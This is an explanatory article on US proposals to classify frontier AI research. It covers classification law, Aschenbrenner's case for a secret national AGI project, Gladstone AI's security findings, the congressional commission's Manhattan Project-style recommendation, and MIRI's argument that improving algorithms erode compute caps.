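# Proposals to classify frontier AI research as a national secret

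## What classifying AI research would mean

Proposals to classify frontier AI research would place the work behind the most capable AI models under the secrecy rules that the US government applies to weapons and intelligence. A handful of companies with very large computing clusters, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now do most of that work and largely decide for themselves what to publish. Since 2024, several writers and one US congressional commission have called for the state to direct and fund a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Their model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort that produced the first atomic bombs. Some of them would also make AI research methods state secrets. Other writers want to restrict research to slow AI down, and others oppose classification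 altogether.

The US government uses "classified" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it can mean almost anything kept secret. Much of the argument about AI depends on the government's meaning.

### How the United States classifies information

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Presidents, rather than Congress, have written most of the rules. The current ones are in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009 and no later president appears to have replaced. An official marks information Confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to cause "damage" to national security, Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The official must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must leave the information unclassified if they have significant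 doubt about the need to classify it.

Few people may decide to classify information in the first place. They are the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and officials to whom one of these has delegated the authority in writing. Everyone else who handles secrets carries existing markings over to new documents. An analyst who summarizes a Secret report marks the summary Secret, often after checking a classification guide, in which an agency lists what is classified and at what level. If the government classified AI methods, researchers would have to check their draft papers and conference talks against such a guide.

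To be classified, information must fit one of eight categories. AI fits most easily under "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", though another category covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it, which matters a good deal when the researchers work for a private company. Officials may not classify anything to hide lawbreaking, spare an organization embarrassment or restrain competition. If they cannot set an earlier release date, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Ten years is a long time in AI; the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, dates from 2017 and would have stayed secret until 2027 if it had been classified that year under the default.

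To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The person must also have a "need to know", which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require that particular information to carry out, or help with, a lawful government function. Even a Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't give access to everything classified at that level. Public interest doesn't count as a need to know, so an independent scientist who wanted to check a claim about a classified model would first have to become part of a government task.

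The government protects its most sensitive material with compartments, which are closed lists of cleared people. Intelligence agencies have their own compartment system. Other agencies usually use special access programmes, which ordinarily only a few senior officials, such as the secretaries of defence and energy, may set up. These officials must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its classification level will not protect it, and they must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". In extreme cases, an agency head can deny access to everyone at the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the government, except its director.

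### What there is to hide

"AI research" covers several things that a government could make secret separately, and outsiders learn something different from each.

The most obvious candidate for classification is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who copies them has the model. When a company releases its weights, outsiders can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and look inside it for behaviour that ordinary use would not reveal. If the company keeps the weights private but sells access to the model, outsiders can still learn a fair amount about what it does by asking it questions and measuring the answers.

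Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists securing these secrets and securing model weights as separate problems. The separation makes sense because a person can memorize a method and take it elsewhere without copying any files. When a method is published, outsiders can judge whether a gain came from a better idea or a bigger computer, and whether a rival could soon repeat it.

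Classification could also cover details of training runs, such as how much computing each one used, when it began and what it cost. Forecasters use these figures to estimate how fast the inputs to AI are growing and what the next generation of models might look like. A government would struggle to hide all of this, because large data centres are visible from the air and draw a lot of power, but it could still hide which model a data centre was training.

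Evaluation results are models' scores on tests of ability and safety. Some of these tests measure dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems, and developers may run them with the safeguards switched off. Customers cannot repeat such a test on the product they buy, so the published result may be the only evidence they get. Some of this work is already becoming classified. In a June 2026 executive order, the White House told several departments to develop and maintain "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.

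A government could also conceal that a model exists. Under Obama's order, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds certain records if their existence is itself classified. This would affect outsiders most, because they would not know what to ask about. It would also lengthen the public lag, the time between when a developer has a capability and when outsiders can observe it, by an amount outsiders could not estimate.

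Officials can classify a collection of harmless facts under the government's control if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Figures on chips, electricity and staffing at a state-run AI project could well qualify.

### One discovery under five sets of rules

Suppose a researcher at an AI company finds a training method that halves the computing needed for a frontier model. What happens next depends on which of at least five degrees of secrecy applies.

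The mildest form of secrecy is the trade secret, which is how companies protect AI research findings now. The company decides who learns of a method and when to publish it, and its researchers need permission to publish. A researcher who takes the method to a competitor risks a lawsuit and, under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, up to ten years in prison, or 15 if she meant to benefit a foreign government. But a competitor who works out the same method independently has done nothing wrong and may publish it immediately.

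Under confidential reporting, the company tells only the government. The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has a similar arrangement for finished models. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) explains that the order calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them. If the scheme were extended to methods, a few officials would learn them and the company would remain free to publish. A company that declined a voluntary request would break no law. The risk of punishment would fall mainly on the officials, because a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year.

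Export control works differently. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone shares certain "dual-use" technology, meaning technology with civil and military uses, with a foreigner. This can include sharing it with a foreign citizen inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Whether the researcher needs a licence depends on the nature of the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a legal briefing from early 2026. If the method needed a licence for China, she could discuss it with her American colleagues but might have to keep it from a Chinese colleague on a work visa. The dual-use rules generally don't cover published technology, so the company could post the method for anyone to read, yet break the law by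 explaining it privately to that colleague beforehand. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Most people who talk of classifying AI mean classification by marking. It would reach the researcher if, say, her company were doing the work under a federal contract. A contractor who believes a new finding needs classifying has to protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. Once an official marks the method Secret, only cleared people with a need to know may discuss it. Many of her colleagues would lose access to their own project, especially foreign citizens, who can rarely get a clearance. Neither she nor the company could publish. She could challenge the marking within the classification system and appeal to an interagency panel. The penalties in Obama's order are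 those an employer can impose, such as reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of access. Prison sentences come from other laws, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years for disclosing defence information without authority and up to life, or in some cases death, for passing it to a foreign power.

The strictest form of classification covers information that is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official has marked it. The United States applies this rule to nuclear weapons and some related nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, which call such information Restricted Data. Congress would presumably have to pass a new law to extend the rule to AI. If it did, a new method would be secret as soon as a researcher wrote it on a whiteboard. She could not lawfully show it to an uncleared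 colleague, and nobody could publish it until the government released it. Under the nuclear law, disclosure with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can be punished by life imprisonment, and until 1969 it could be punished by death.

Four of the five degrees can carry long prison terms, so they differ more in whom they bind than in how severely they punish. If a second researcher found the same method independently and with private money, a born-secret law would bind him, but trade-secret law or a Secret marking on someone else's government contract would not. This difference matters a great deal in AI, where several companies pursue the same ideas at the same time.

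### Whether fundamental research stays open

American policy has long had a presumption against secrecy in basic science. Ronald Reagan set it down in September 1985 in the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, better known as National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). His administration worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had found that much technology did leak, but that universities and open scientific communication played a minor part. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control, agencies were to use formal classification, not some vaguer restriction, and decide on it before awarding a grant.

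The directive made one exception, for restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so Congress can still limit research by law. At the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole.

The policy still stands after four decades. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in May 2010, when Under Secretary Ashton Carter wrote that his department would not restrict the results of fundamental research unless the work was classified, as the Federation of American Scientists (2010) reported. The policy's principles "largely govern federal research policy today", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), which adds that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found them still valid in 2024.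 The legal briefing from early 2026 also treats the directive as current but warns universities that the government may narrow the protection. In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) described American research as open and promised to roll back over-classification that keeps experts out of national security work.

So far, the US government has restricted whom researchers work with more than what they publish. The Pentagon now bars recipients of its fundamental-research awards from working with any entity on a US restricted list, a change the House Select Committee on China welcomed in *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). The National Science Foundation announced a similar ban in July, according to the Select Committee on China (2026). Researchers under these rules can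 still publish their findings.

None of this protects much frontier AI research, however. NSDD-189 covers federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, and it explicitly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research. It therefore covers a university group with a federal grant to study how neural networks learn, but not a company that pays for its own training methods and keeps them to itself.

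### Secrecy, money and ownership

The Manhattan Project was secret, and the government both funded it and owned its plants. Proposals modeled on it tend to combine secrecy, government funding and government ownership, though each is a separate choice. Federal grants pay for much university science that anyone can read. NASA is a government agency that publishes most of its science. Lockheed, a private company, built the F-117 stealth aircraft in secret with government money. AI companies keep secrets today, although the government neither owns them nor has ordered any secrecy.

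The same holds in writing about AI's future. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project", in which the government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. They ask how to secure weights and algorithmic secrets in that scenario, but also in one where private companies carry on under light regulation and another where countries agree to halt frontier work.

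These choices often go together because officials can classify only information that the government owns, commissioned or controls. A plan to classify a company's methods therefore needs some tie between the company and the state. Nationalization, in which the state takes ownership or effective control of the company or its frontier work, would create that tie, but so could an ordinary contract that leaves the shareholders in place. A government could also fund an AGI programme, or even own one, and still publish everything it found.

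## The case for a secret national project to win a race

The best-known case for putting frontier AI research behind government security came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He had earlier written an internal memo criticizing the company's security. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays arguing that American AI companies were about to build the most powerful weapon in the country's history and were guarding it like ordinary office software. Within a year, a commission that advises Congress had called for a national AGI programme, and a consultancy, Gladstone AI, had studied how one might run. The three differ a good deal on secrecy, though people often speak of them as a single proposal. The commission didn't ask for secrecy at all.

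### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner makes his case across several essays. Its main steps, put in order, are these:

1. AGI could arrive by about 2027, and AI systems that do AI research could soon turn it into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A lead of even a few months might then decide a military contest.
2. A lead in AI rests on two things that a spy can copy: model weights and algorithmic secrets.
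3. Private companies cannot protect either one from a state that is determined to steal it.
4. Only the government has the powers and expertise to do so. The most advanced work must therefore move under its security, and preparations must start early because securing weights takes years.

The first step is largely an extrapolation. Aschenbrenner measured progress in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods, and extended the trend towards the end of the decade. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024) replied in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast's assumptions needed further scrutiny. Nobody can check the forecast yet because its date has not arrived. The date affects how long secrecy would have to last, as well as how urgent the project is. If AGI comes in 2027, secrecy has to hold for only a year or two to serve its main purpose, but if it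 comes in 2040, researchers would have to work under clearances for well over a decade, and the country would bear the drawbacks throughout.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead for safety as well as military reasons. He argues that with a lead of a year or two, it could spend an extra six months making sure its systems were under control, whereas with only a month or two it would have to rush. He most fears the theft of the weights of an AI that can do AI research, because China could immediately use the copy for its own research and the American lead would vanish just when it mattered.

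Aschenbrenner argues that companies cannot keep out foreign spies. He lists what hackers have managed elsewhere, such as breaking into an iPhone using only its phone number and infiltrating an atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection. He also cites the case of a Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI code. The engineer had pasted the code into the Notes app on his work laptop and exported it as PDF files. Aschenbrenner says Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0, on a scale where level 4 gives a company some chance against the most capable states.

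This is good evidence that the companies were badly protected in 2024, but weaker evidence that they could never protect themselves. For that claim he relies on one unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made the theft its top priority, even after an all-out private effort to protect them. The expert thought it would take something close to a government project to push China's chances below 10 percent.

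Aschenbrenner argues that only the state can vet employees intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking and draw on the experience of agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA). He concedes that the government's own security record isn't perfect, and he lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from it. He wants researchers to work in the kind of sealed rooms where intelligence officers read secret documents, and data centres to have no connection to outside networks. Staff would need clearances, see only their own part of the work and accept constant monitoring. These are the working conditions of a Top Secret programme, though he spends little time on classification law.

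Such rules would slow researchers down. Aschenbrenner treats this as a collective action problem. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown on its own may fall behind its competitors, but if every company accepts it, the country keeps a lead that China would otherwise steal. He says progress at 90 percent speed is better than no lead at all. The argument depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which is an illustration, not a measurement. If compartments stopped researchers from hearing about each other's failed experiments, the slowdown could be much larger, and the rules might do more damage to a programme than spying would.

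### Why methods matter as much as models

Aschenbrenner thinks algorithmic secrets need protection at least as urgently as model weights, so his plan would restrict much of the AI research that a plan to protect only weights could leave open.

One reason is that researchers in 2024 were already developing the methods that would go into an AGI, and a method that leaked then would still be useful in 2027. By contrast, he points out, a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done little for China in 2024, and nobody can steal the weights of an AGI before somebody trains one.

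Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms improve the efficiency of training by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, a rival two years behind on methods would need 10 times as much computing to get the same result, and a rival four years behind would need 100 times as much. He accordingly values the secrets that American companies could accumulate before AGI at 10 to 100 times China's computing power. He estimates that export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, so on these figures one year of leaked methods would cancel the controls.

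The calculation depends on Chinese researchers not finding the same methods themselves. Aschenbrenner thought they might fail to find the most important ones. He expected companies to run out of text to train on, a limit he called the "data wall", and thought that whoever got past it would have the most valuable secret in the field. One possible route he named was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from success and failure at tasks. But seven months later the Chinese company DeepSeek, perhaps helped by leaks, released R1, a model trained to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and published an account of its method.

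Aschenbrenner thinks such secrets can be kept, even though an expert can explain many of them in a short conversation. He guesses that only a few dozen people at each company need to know the details of a given breakthrough. He cites quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's talk with a competitor. But those firms keep their secrets without government help, so the example supports his second step better than his third. He would answer that trading firms face competitors and employees who change jobs, while AI companies will face the full force of Chinese intelligence.

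Aschenbrenner's historical model is the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing work on nuclear fission. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite might serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a chain reaction can continue. Szilard asked him to keep the result quiet, and Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early the next year the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. With no American figures to check against, the German project pursued heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it.

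Some historians think the mistake mattered less, because German army scientists learned that impurities had spoiled the measurement and still judged pure graphite too expensive. Fermi withheld his result at a colleague's request, before any government had classified it. The story supports keeping methods secret, but it doesn't show that a state has to run the research.

### How "the Project" would form

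Aschenbrenner's account of a government takeover is mostly a prediction. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him calling himself "a big believer in the American private sector" who would "almost never" want heavy government involvement in industry. Dubach finds this hard to reconcile with the plan, which he considers the largest peacetime nationalization in American history.

Aschenbrenner expects a startling demonstration, an attack or an accident to prompt Washington to act. By 2027 or 2028, the government would draw the leading companies into a single effort that he calls "the Project", and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would not need to buy shares in the companies. *AGI as National Security*, an unsigned summary of his essay, compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed and says the companies would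 "voluntarily" merge into the national effort. The summary's quotation marks around "voluntarily" suggest that he thinks the companies would have little choice.

A secret national project would give a small group of officials and researchers control of an enormously powerful technology, out of public view. In a passage Dubach also quotes, Aschenbrenner reassures readers that American checks and balances have held for more than 200 years. Others who want a national project find this much too optimistic.

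### What Gladstone AI heard from insiders

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the practical side of the idea. Jeremie and Edouard Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. Over 12 months they interviewed more than 100 people, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, constitutional lawyers and builders of data centres. In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers, who assessed it as an attacker would.

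One of the soldiers thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000. The head of security estimated that this would shut down the site, which the Harrises value at $2 billion, for at least six months and perhaps a year. Simple add-ons would block the cheapest version of the attack. The brothers also see sabotage as a threat to secrecy, because a project that lost its secure data centre during a race would have to stop or move its work somewhere less secure.

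The brothers also give a reason for government involvement that is largely separate from the companies' carelessness. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies don't follow any such rule, so they argue that Beijing may at any given moment know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. One former researcher told them that companies tried to stop technical staff from talking to the government.

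Most of the strongest claims come from people whom the brothers don't name.

| Claim | Who makes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US labs | A former defence official with counterintelligence experience, and the Harrises themselves | Public cases of attempted and successful theft, but not the claim about every lab |
| Two flaws at OpenAI together allowed someone to reach and copy its most valuable weights, and managers left them unfixed for months | One former OpenAI researcher | Nothing; he didn't know whether OpenAI had since fixed them |
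| China obtained unpublished Google research and made it available to university students | A former senior intelligence official | Nothing; the cases are not public |
| Well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad | A senior researcher at a leading lab | Roughly, from authors' public biographies |
| One insight can make training ten times more efficient, and an expert can pass it on in ten minutes | Current and former lab researchers | Partly, from methods that companies have published |
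| One Taiwanese company makes 70 percent of the controller chips that monitor and manage servers | The Harrises | Yes, from market data |

Anonymity is normal in this kind of work, since some of these people could lose a job or a clearance by speaking openly. But the most important claim is one of the hardest to check. The brothers tell readers to assume that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret US companies have and has passed those secrets on to Chinese companies, though they add in a footnote that they have no specific information about which companies received them. They also blacked out many passages, including parts of their recommendations, so readers must take some of the evidence and some of the plan on trust.

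Harris and Harris point out that DeepSeek used three fairly simple techniques to make an earlier model, V3, more than ten times as efficient. They take this as proof of how much a single idea can be worth. It also suggests that Chinese engineers can come up with such ideas themselves, which American secrecy would not prevent. The brothers accept that China is making significant progress of its own and conclude that the United States must work to disrupt Chinese projects as well as guard American ones.

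They would keep the project's methods secret, but not its existence. Everyone they consulted on the question agreed that a superintelligence cluster would use too much energy to conceal. Their intelligence sources said that splitting it among several sites wouldn't help because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. China would know about the project from the start, and the brothers expect it to speed up its own work in response.

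Everyone on the project would need vetting, including questions about relatives abroad and continuous monitoring of communications. Harris and Harris think the ordinary Top Secret process is too slow and makes poor use of available information, so they would rely partly on private background checks. They would also expand a programme that helps the national laboratories employ foreigners, since a large fraction of the best researchers come from abroad. They want new buildings far from cities, partly because local records and freedom of information requests, which outsiders use to follow what is being built, could reveal sensitive security details.

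The brothers disagree sharply with Aschenbrenner about oversight. They believe that the country's checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", because one person at a computer might be able to launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else's approval. Borrowing from the nuclear chain of command, they propose that several leaders with different responsibilities approve each major decision. A full-time official would judge whether the AI was still under control and report directly to the project's leadership. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection for raising concerns, and the oversight team would talk to them directly instead of relying only on their managers.

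The brothers leave some of the hardest questions open, such as how many people must approve a decision and how the leaders would answer to elected officials. They want the country to commit publicly to "as much transparency and oversight as we can", but they also want to limit who knows about major decisions, and they admit that security will keep the group in charge small. They recognize that these aims conflict and don't claim to have resolved the conflict.

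They also don't assume that victory would be safe. They asked 12 current or former researchers at AI companies how likely people were to lose control of a superintelligence, and typical answers ranged from 10 to 80 percent. The brothers therefore want the United States to have the option of not building one. They are optimistic that researchers can solve the control problem well enough, but secrecy would achieve nothing if the project won the race and then lost control of the superintelligence.

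### What the congressional commission asked for

Congress set up the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study how trade and economic relations with China affect national security. Its 12 members, appointed by party leaders in Congress, unanimously approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before anyone else. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the recommendation immediately getting AI policy researchers' attention.

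The commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally funds the government a year at a time, which makes it hard to commit to a data centre that takes several years to build. The commission also recommended that the defence secretary give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system the Pentagon uses to get urgent supplies. A manufacturer that receives a DX order for electrical transformers, for example, must fill it before lower-rated and ordinary commercial orders. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the rating to the armoured trucks it was rushing to Iraq.

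Neither step would make anything secret. The commissioners' recommendation didn't include classification, clearances, secure laboratories or limits on publication. Journalists introduced the idea of secrecy when they explained the analogy. The Washington Times (2024), for instance, reported that the commission had taken "the secret World War II-era crash project" as its model.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained it differently in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He named both the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project as examples of government contracting with industry. Critics still found it telling that the commissioners had compared their proposal to the Manhattan Project rather than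 to Apollo, which showed its moon landing on live television.

Once the government was paying for the research, a future administration could still classify the results without a new law from Congress. In its text, the commission neither asks for this nor rules it out.

The recommendation is vague about its goal too. The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but then add that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second, so Congress would need to know which one it was funding. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters on the day of publication that the commission hadn't offered any specific investment strategies either.

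### Whether China is racing to AGI

Commissioner Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, explained the urgency to Martina and Tong by saying that "China is racing towards AGI". Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly say that they want to build AGI. It is disputed whether the Chinese state has also made it a national goal and is mobilizing resources to get there first.

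In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the technology chapter of its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that China was making rapid advances and notable investments in AI for economic and military purposes, but judged its success "mixed". The United States led in AI models and total computing power and, together with its partners, had better chips. The commission described a Chinese drive for technological leadership and self-sufficiency that also covered batteries, biotechnology and quantum computing. None of these key findings mentions a Chinese AGI programme, so they don't establish that China is racing to build AGI.

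The journalist Garrison Lovely made this criticism on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in nearly 800 pages, all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He noted that China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030 but described something closer to ordinary industrial growth, with a target of an industry worth about 1 trillion yuan. He also listed technical mistakes in the report, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a "closed model". Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in nuclear missiles that turned out not to exist.

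Lovely claimed only that the commission had failed to show that China was racing. His own evidence has limits. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed most people's expectations of AI, and a government with a secret AGI programme would be unlikely to describe it in a public plan. The technical mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, but they aren't evidence about China.

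Helberg hadn't answered Lovely's request for comment when the criticism appeared. Kuiken came closest to a reply, though he wasn't addressing Lovely. In February 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, he told Axios that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China had moved ahead. In May he went further, saying, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

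This argument for precaution has some force, since waiting for proof could mean waiting too long. But it's hard to see what would count against it, because its proponents can treat an impressive Chinese model as confirmation of the danger and the lack of one as a sign that China is hiding it. The commissioners received classified briefings, and they put some of what they learn into a classified annex when they think it appropriate, so they may have seen evidence that the public has not. Still, Kuiken's advice not to rely on the intelligence agencies suggests that his case didn't depend on classified evidence.

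Harris and Harris offer more concrete evidence. They cite a Chinese AI investment of 1 trillion yuan, announced within days of OpenAI's $100 billion Stargate project in January 2025. They value it at about $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, double the figure at market exchange rates. The state-owned Bank of China promised this money as financing for companies across the AI industry over five years. The promise shows strong state support for AI but provides little evidence about AGI. They also cite reports that DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports because the employees might know trade or state secrets, and that investors who approached the company had to go through provincial Communist Party officials first. Those reports are better evidence that Beijing sees DeepSeek as a strategic asset, but they date from after R1 made the company famous, so they can't show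 what China was doing when Helberg spoke.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it a "saving grace" that the Chinese Communist Party probably didn't yet take AGI seriously enough to mount its most extreme spying efforts, and he didn't claim that the Chinese state was already racing. His case for secrecy assumes only that China would steal the technology once it understood its value, which is easy to believe given its long record of industrial espionage. The case for a crash programme also depends on China already racing, because a country that enters a race alone may persuade its rival to join. A reader could accept Aschenbrenner's worries about theft and still reject the commission's first recommendation.

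The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's more recent *Two Loops*, a research paper from March 2026, repeats the commission's definition of AGI but finds much of China's strength outside the race to build it. Chinese companies release open models that need less computing power to deploy, and factories that use them produce industrial data that competitors can't easily get. The paper warns that China could build a lasting advantage this way even if American controls on training chips worked. An American project that reached AGI first under perfect secrecy would not stop Chinese factories from collecting that data, although a sufficiently capable AGI might make the data matter less.

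### What happened to the recommendation

When Kuiken spoke to Axios in February 2025, no specific bill had emerged. Congress was busy with the budget, and the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. Congress appears not to have created the programme since. It took a much smaller step in the defence authorization act that Donald Trump signed in December 2025, telling the Pentagon to set up a steering committee whose job is only to study and plan for the future of AI, including AGI.

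The commission's priorities also changed. Its November 2025 report led with a proposal for a single body to handle economic statecraft, meaning tools such as export controls and sanctions. Kuiken and his fellow commissioner Leland Miller argued for such an agency on ChinaTalk's podcast *The China Commission's Report*. The 2025 report also proposed a national "Quantum First" goal for 2030, but the AGI programme no longer seems to be among the top priorities.

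The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has two chapters out of ten on China's technology ambitions. One covers how China collects and uses data, and the other covers its attempt to control every layer of the AI industry, "from Wafer to Weights". Neither AGI nor a crash programme appears in the commission's summary of the year's topics, though the summary may not include every recommendation.

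Kuiken, the idea's original sponsor, remains influential. He served as vice chair for the 2026 report and sits on an advisory council on national security at Anthropic, according to his official biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Michael Kuiken*. Large government contracts for AI companies could benefit Anthropic, and also Palantir, which Helberg advised. These ties don't make either man's argument wrong, but they are a reason to want the evidence made public.

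The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a national project so far. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and placed it under the Energy Department. In the order, he compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. Gladstone's interviews had suggested that the same department was the most likely to oversee a superintelligence project, because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and security.

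The mission, however, is meant to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The department is to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, and use them to train AI models and agents for that research. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order doesn't set AGI as a goal. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which remain free to compete with one another.

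The Genesis Mission is only partly secret. Trump published the order, and the Department of Energy named its partners. The order requires the department to vet outside users, protect companies' trade secrets and follow classification rules where they apply. Those rules will certainly apply to some of the work, because some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and much of the information they hold is Restricted Data. But the order does not classify discoveries that OpenAI or Anthropic makes with its own money in its own offices.

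## The case for restricting research in order to slow AI

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, and concluded that the United States should hide its methods and win the race. People who want to slow AI down use nearly the same estimate to argue that governments should restrict research as well as chips and computing power. If training keeps getting more efficient, they argue, governments that control only chips and computing power will eventually lose control over who can build a dangerous system.

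The most detailed version of this argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction. They want an international halt to frontier development, for decades if necessary, until people know how to control such a system. MIRI campaigns for the policy it analyses, so it is not neutral when it answers critics.

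### How better methods erode a cap on computing power

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models.

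But a fixed cap gets weaker every year. Suppose a model takes C operations to train today, and better methods divide that number by g each year. After t years, an equally capable model takes C ÷ gᵗ operations. Barnett estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that frontier models in 2025 took 10 to 100 times as many operations as the cap would allow. A model at the top of that range, with 10²⁶ operations, would fit under the cap once methods had improved 100-fold. If g is 3, that would take log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

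After 8.4 years, the same model would need only 10²² operations. Sixteen H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, could perform that many in about a week. Together, the chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the draft lets people own sixteen without monitoring.

A factor of three may also be too low. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60, which makes a large difference to how long a cap would last:

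| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the model fits under the cap | Years until 16 chips can train it in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

If governments kept lowering the cap, they would have to find and monitor smaller and smaller clusters of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor home computers and think nobody should. They also cite an estimate that progress can jump, with the transformer alone cutting the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. A jump like that could make a cap obsolete with little warning, and governments couldn't take back a published method the way they can seize chips.

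The table assumes that methods would keep improving at the same pace under a cap, but they might not, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power the experiments in each original paper used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concluded that caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically.

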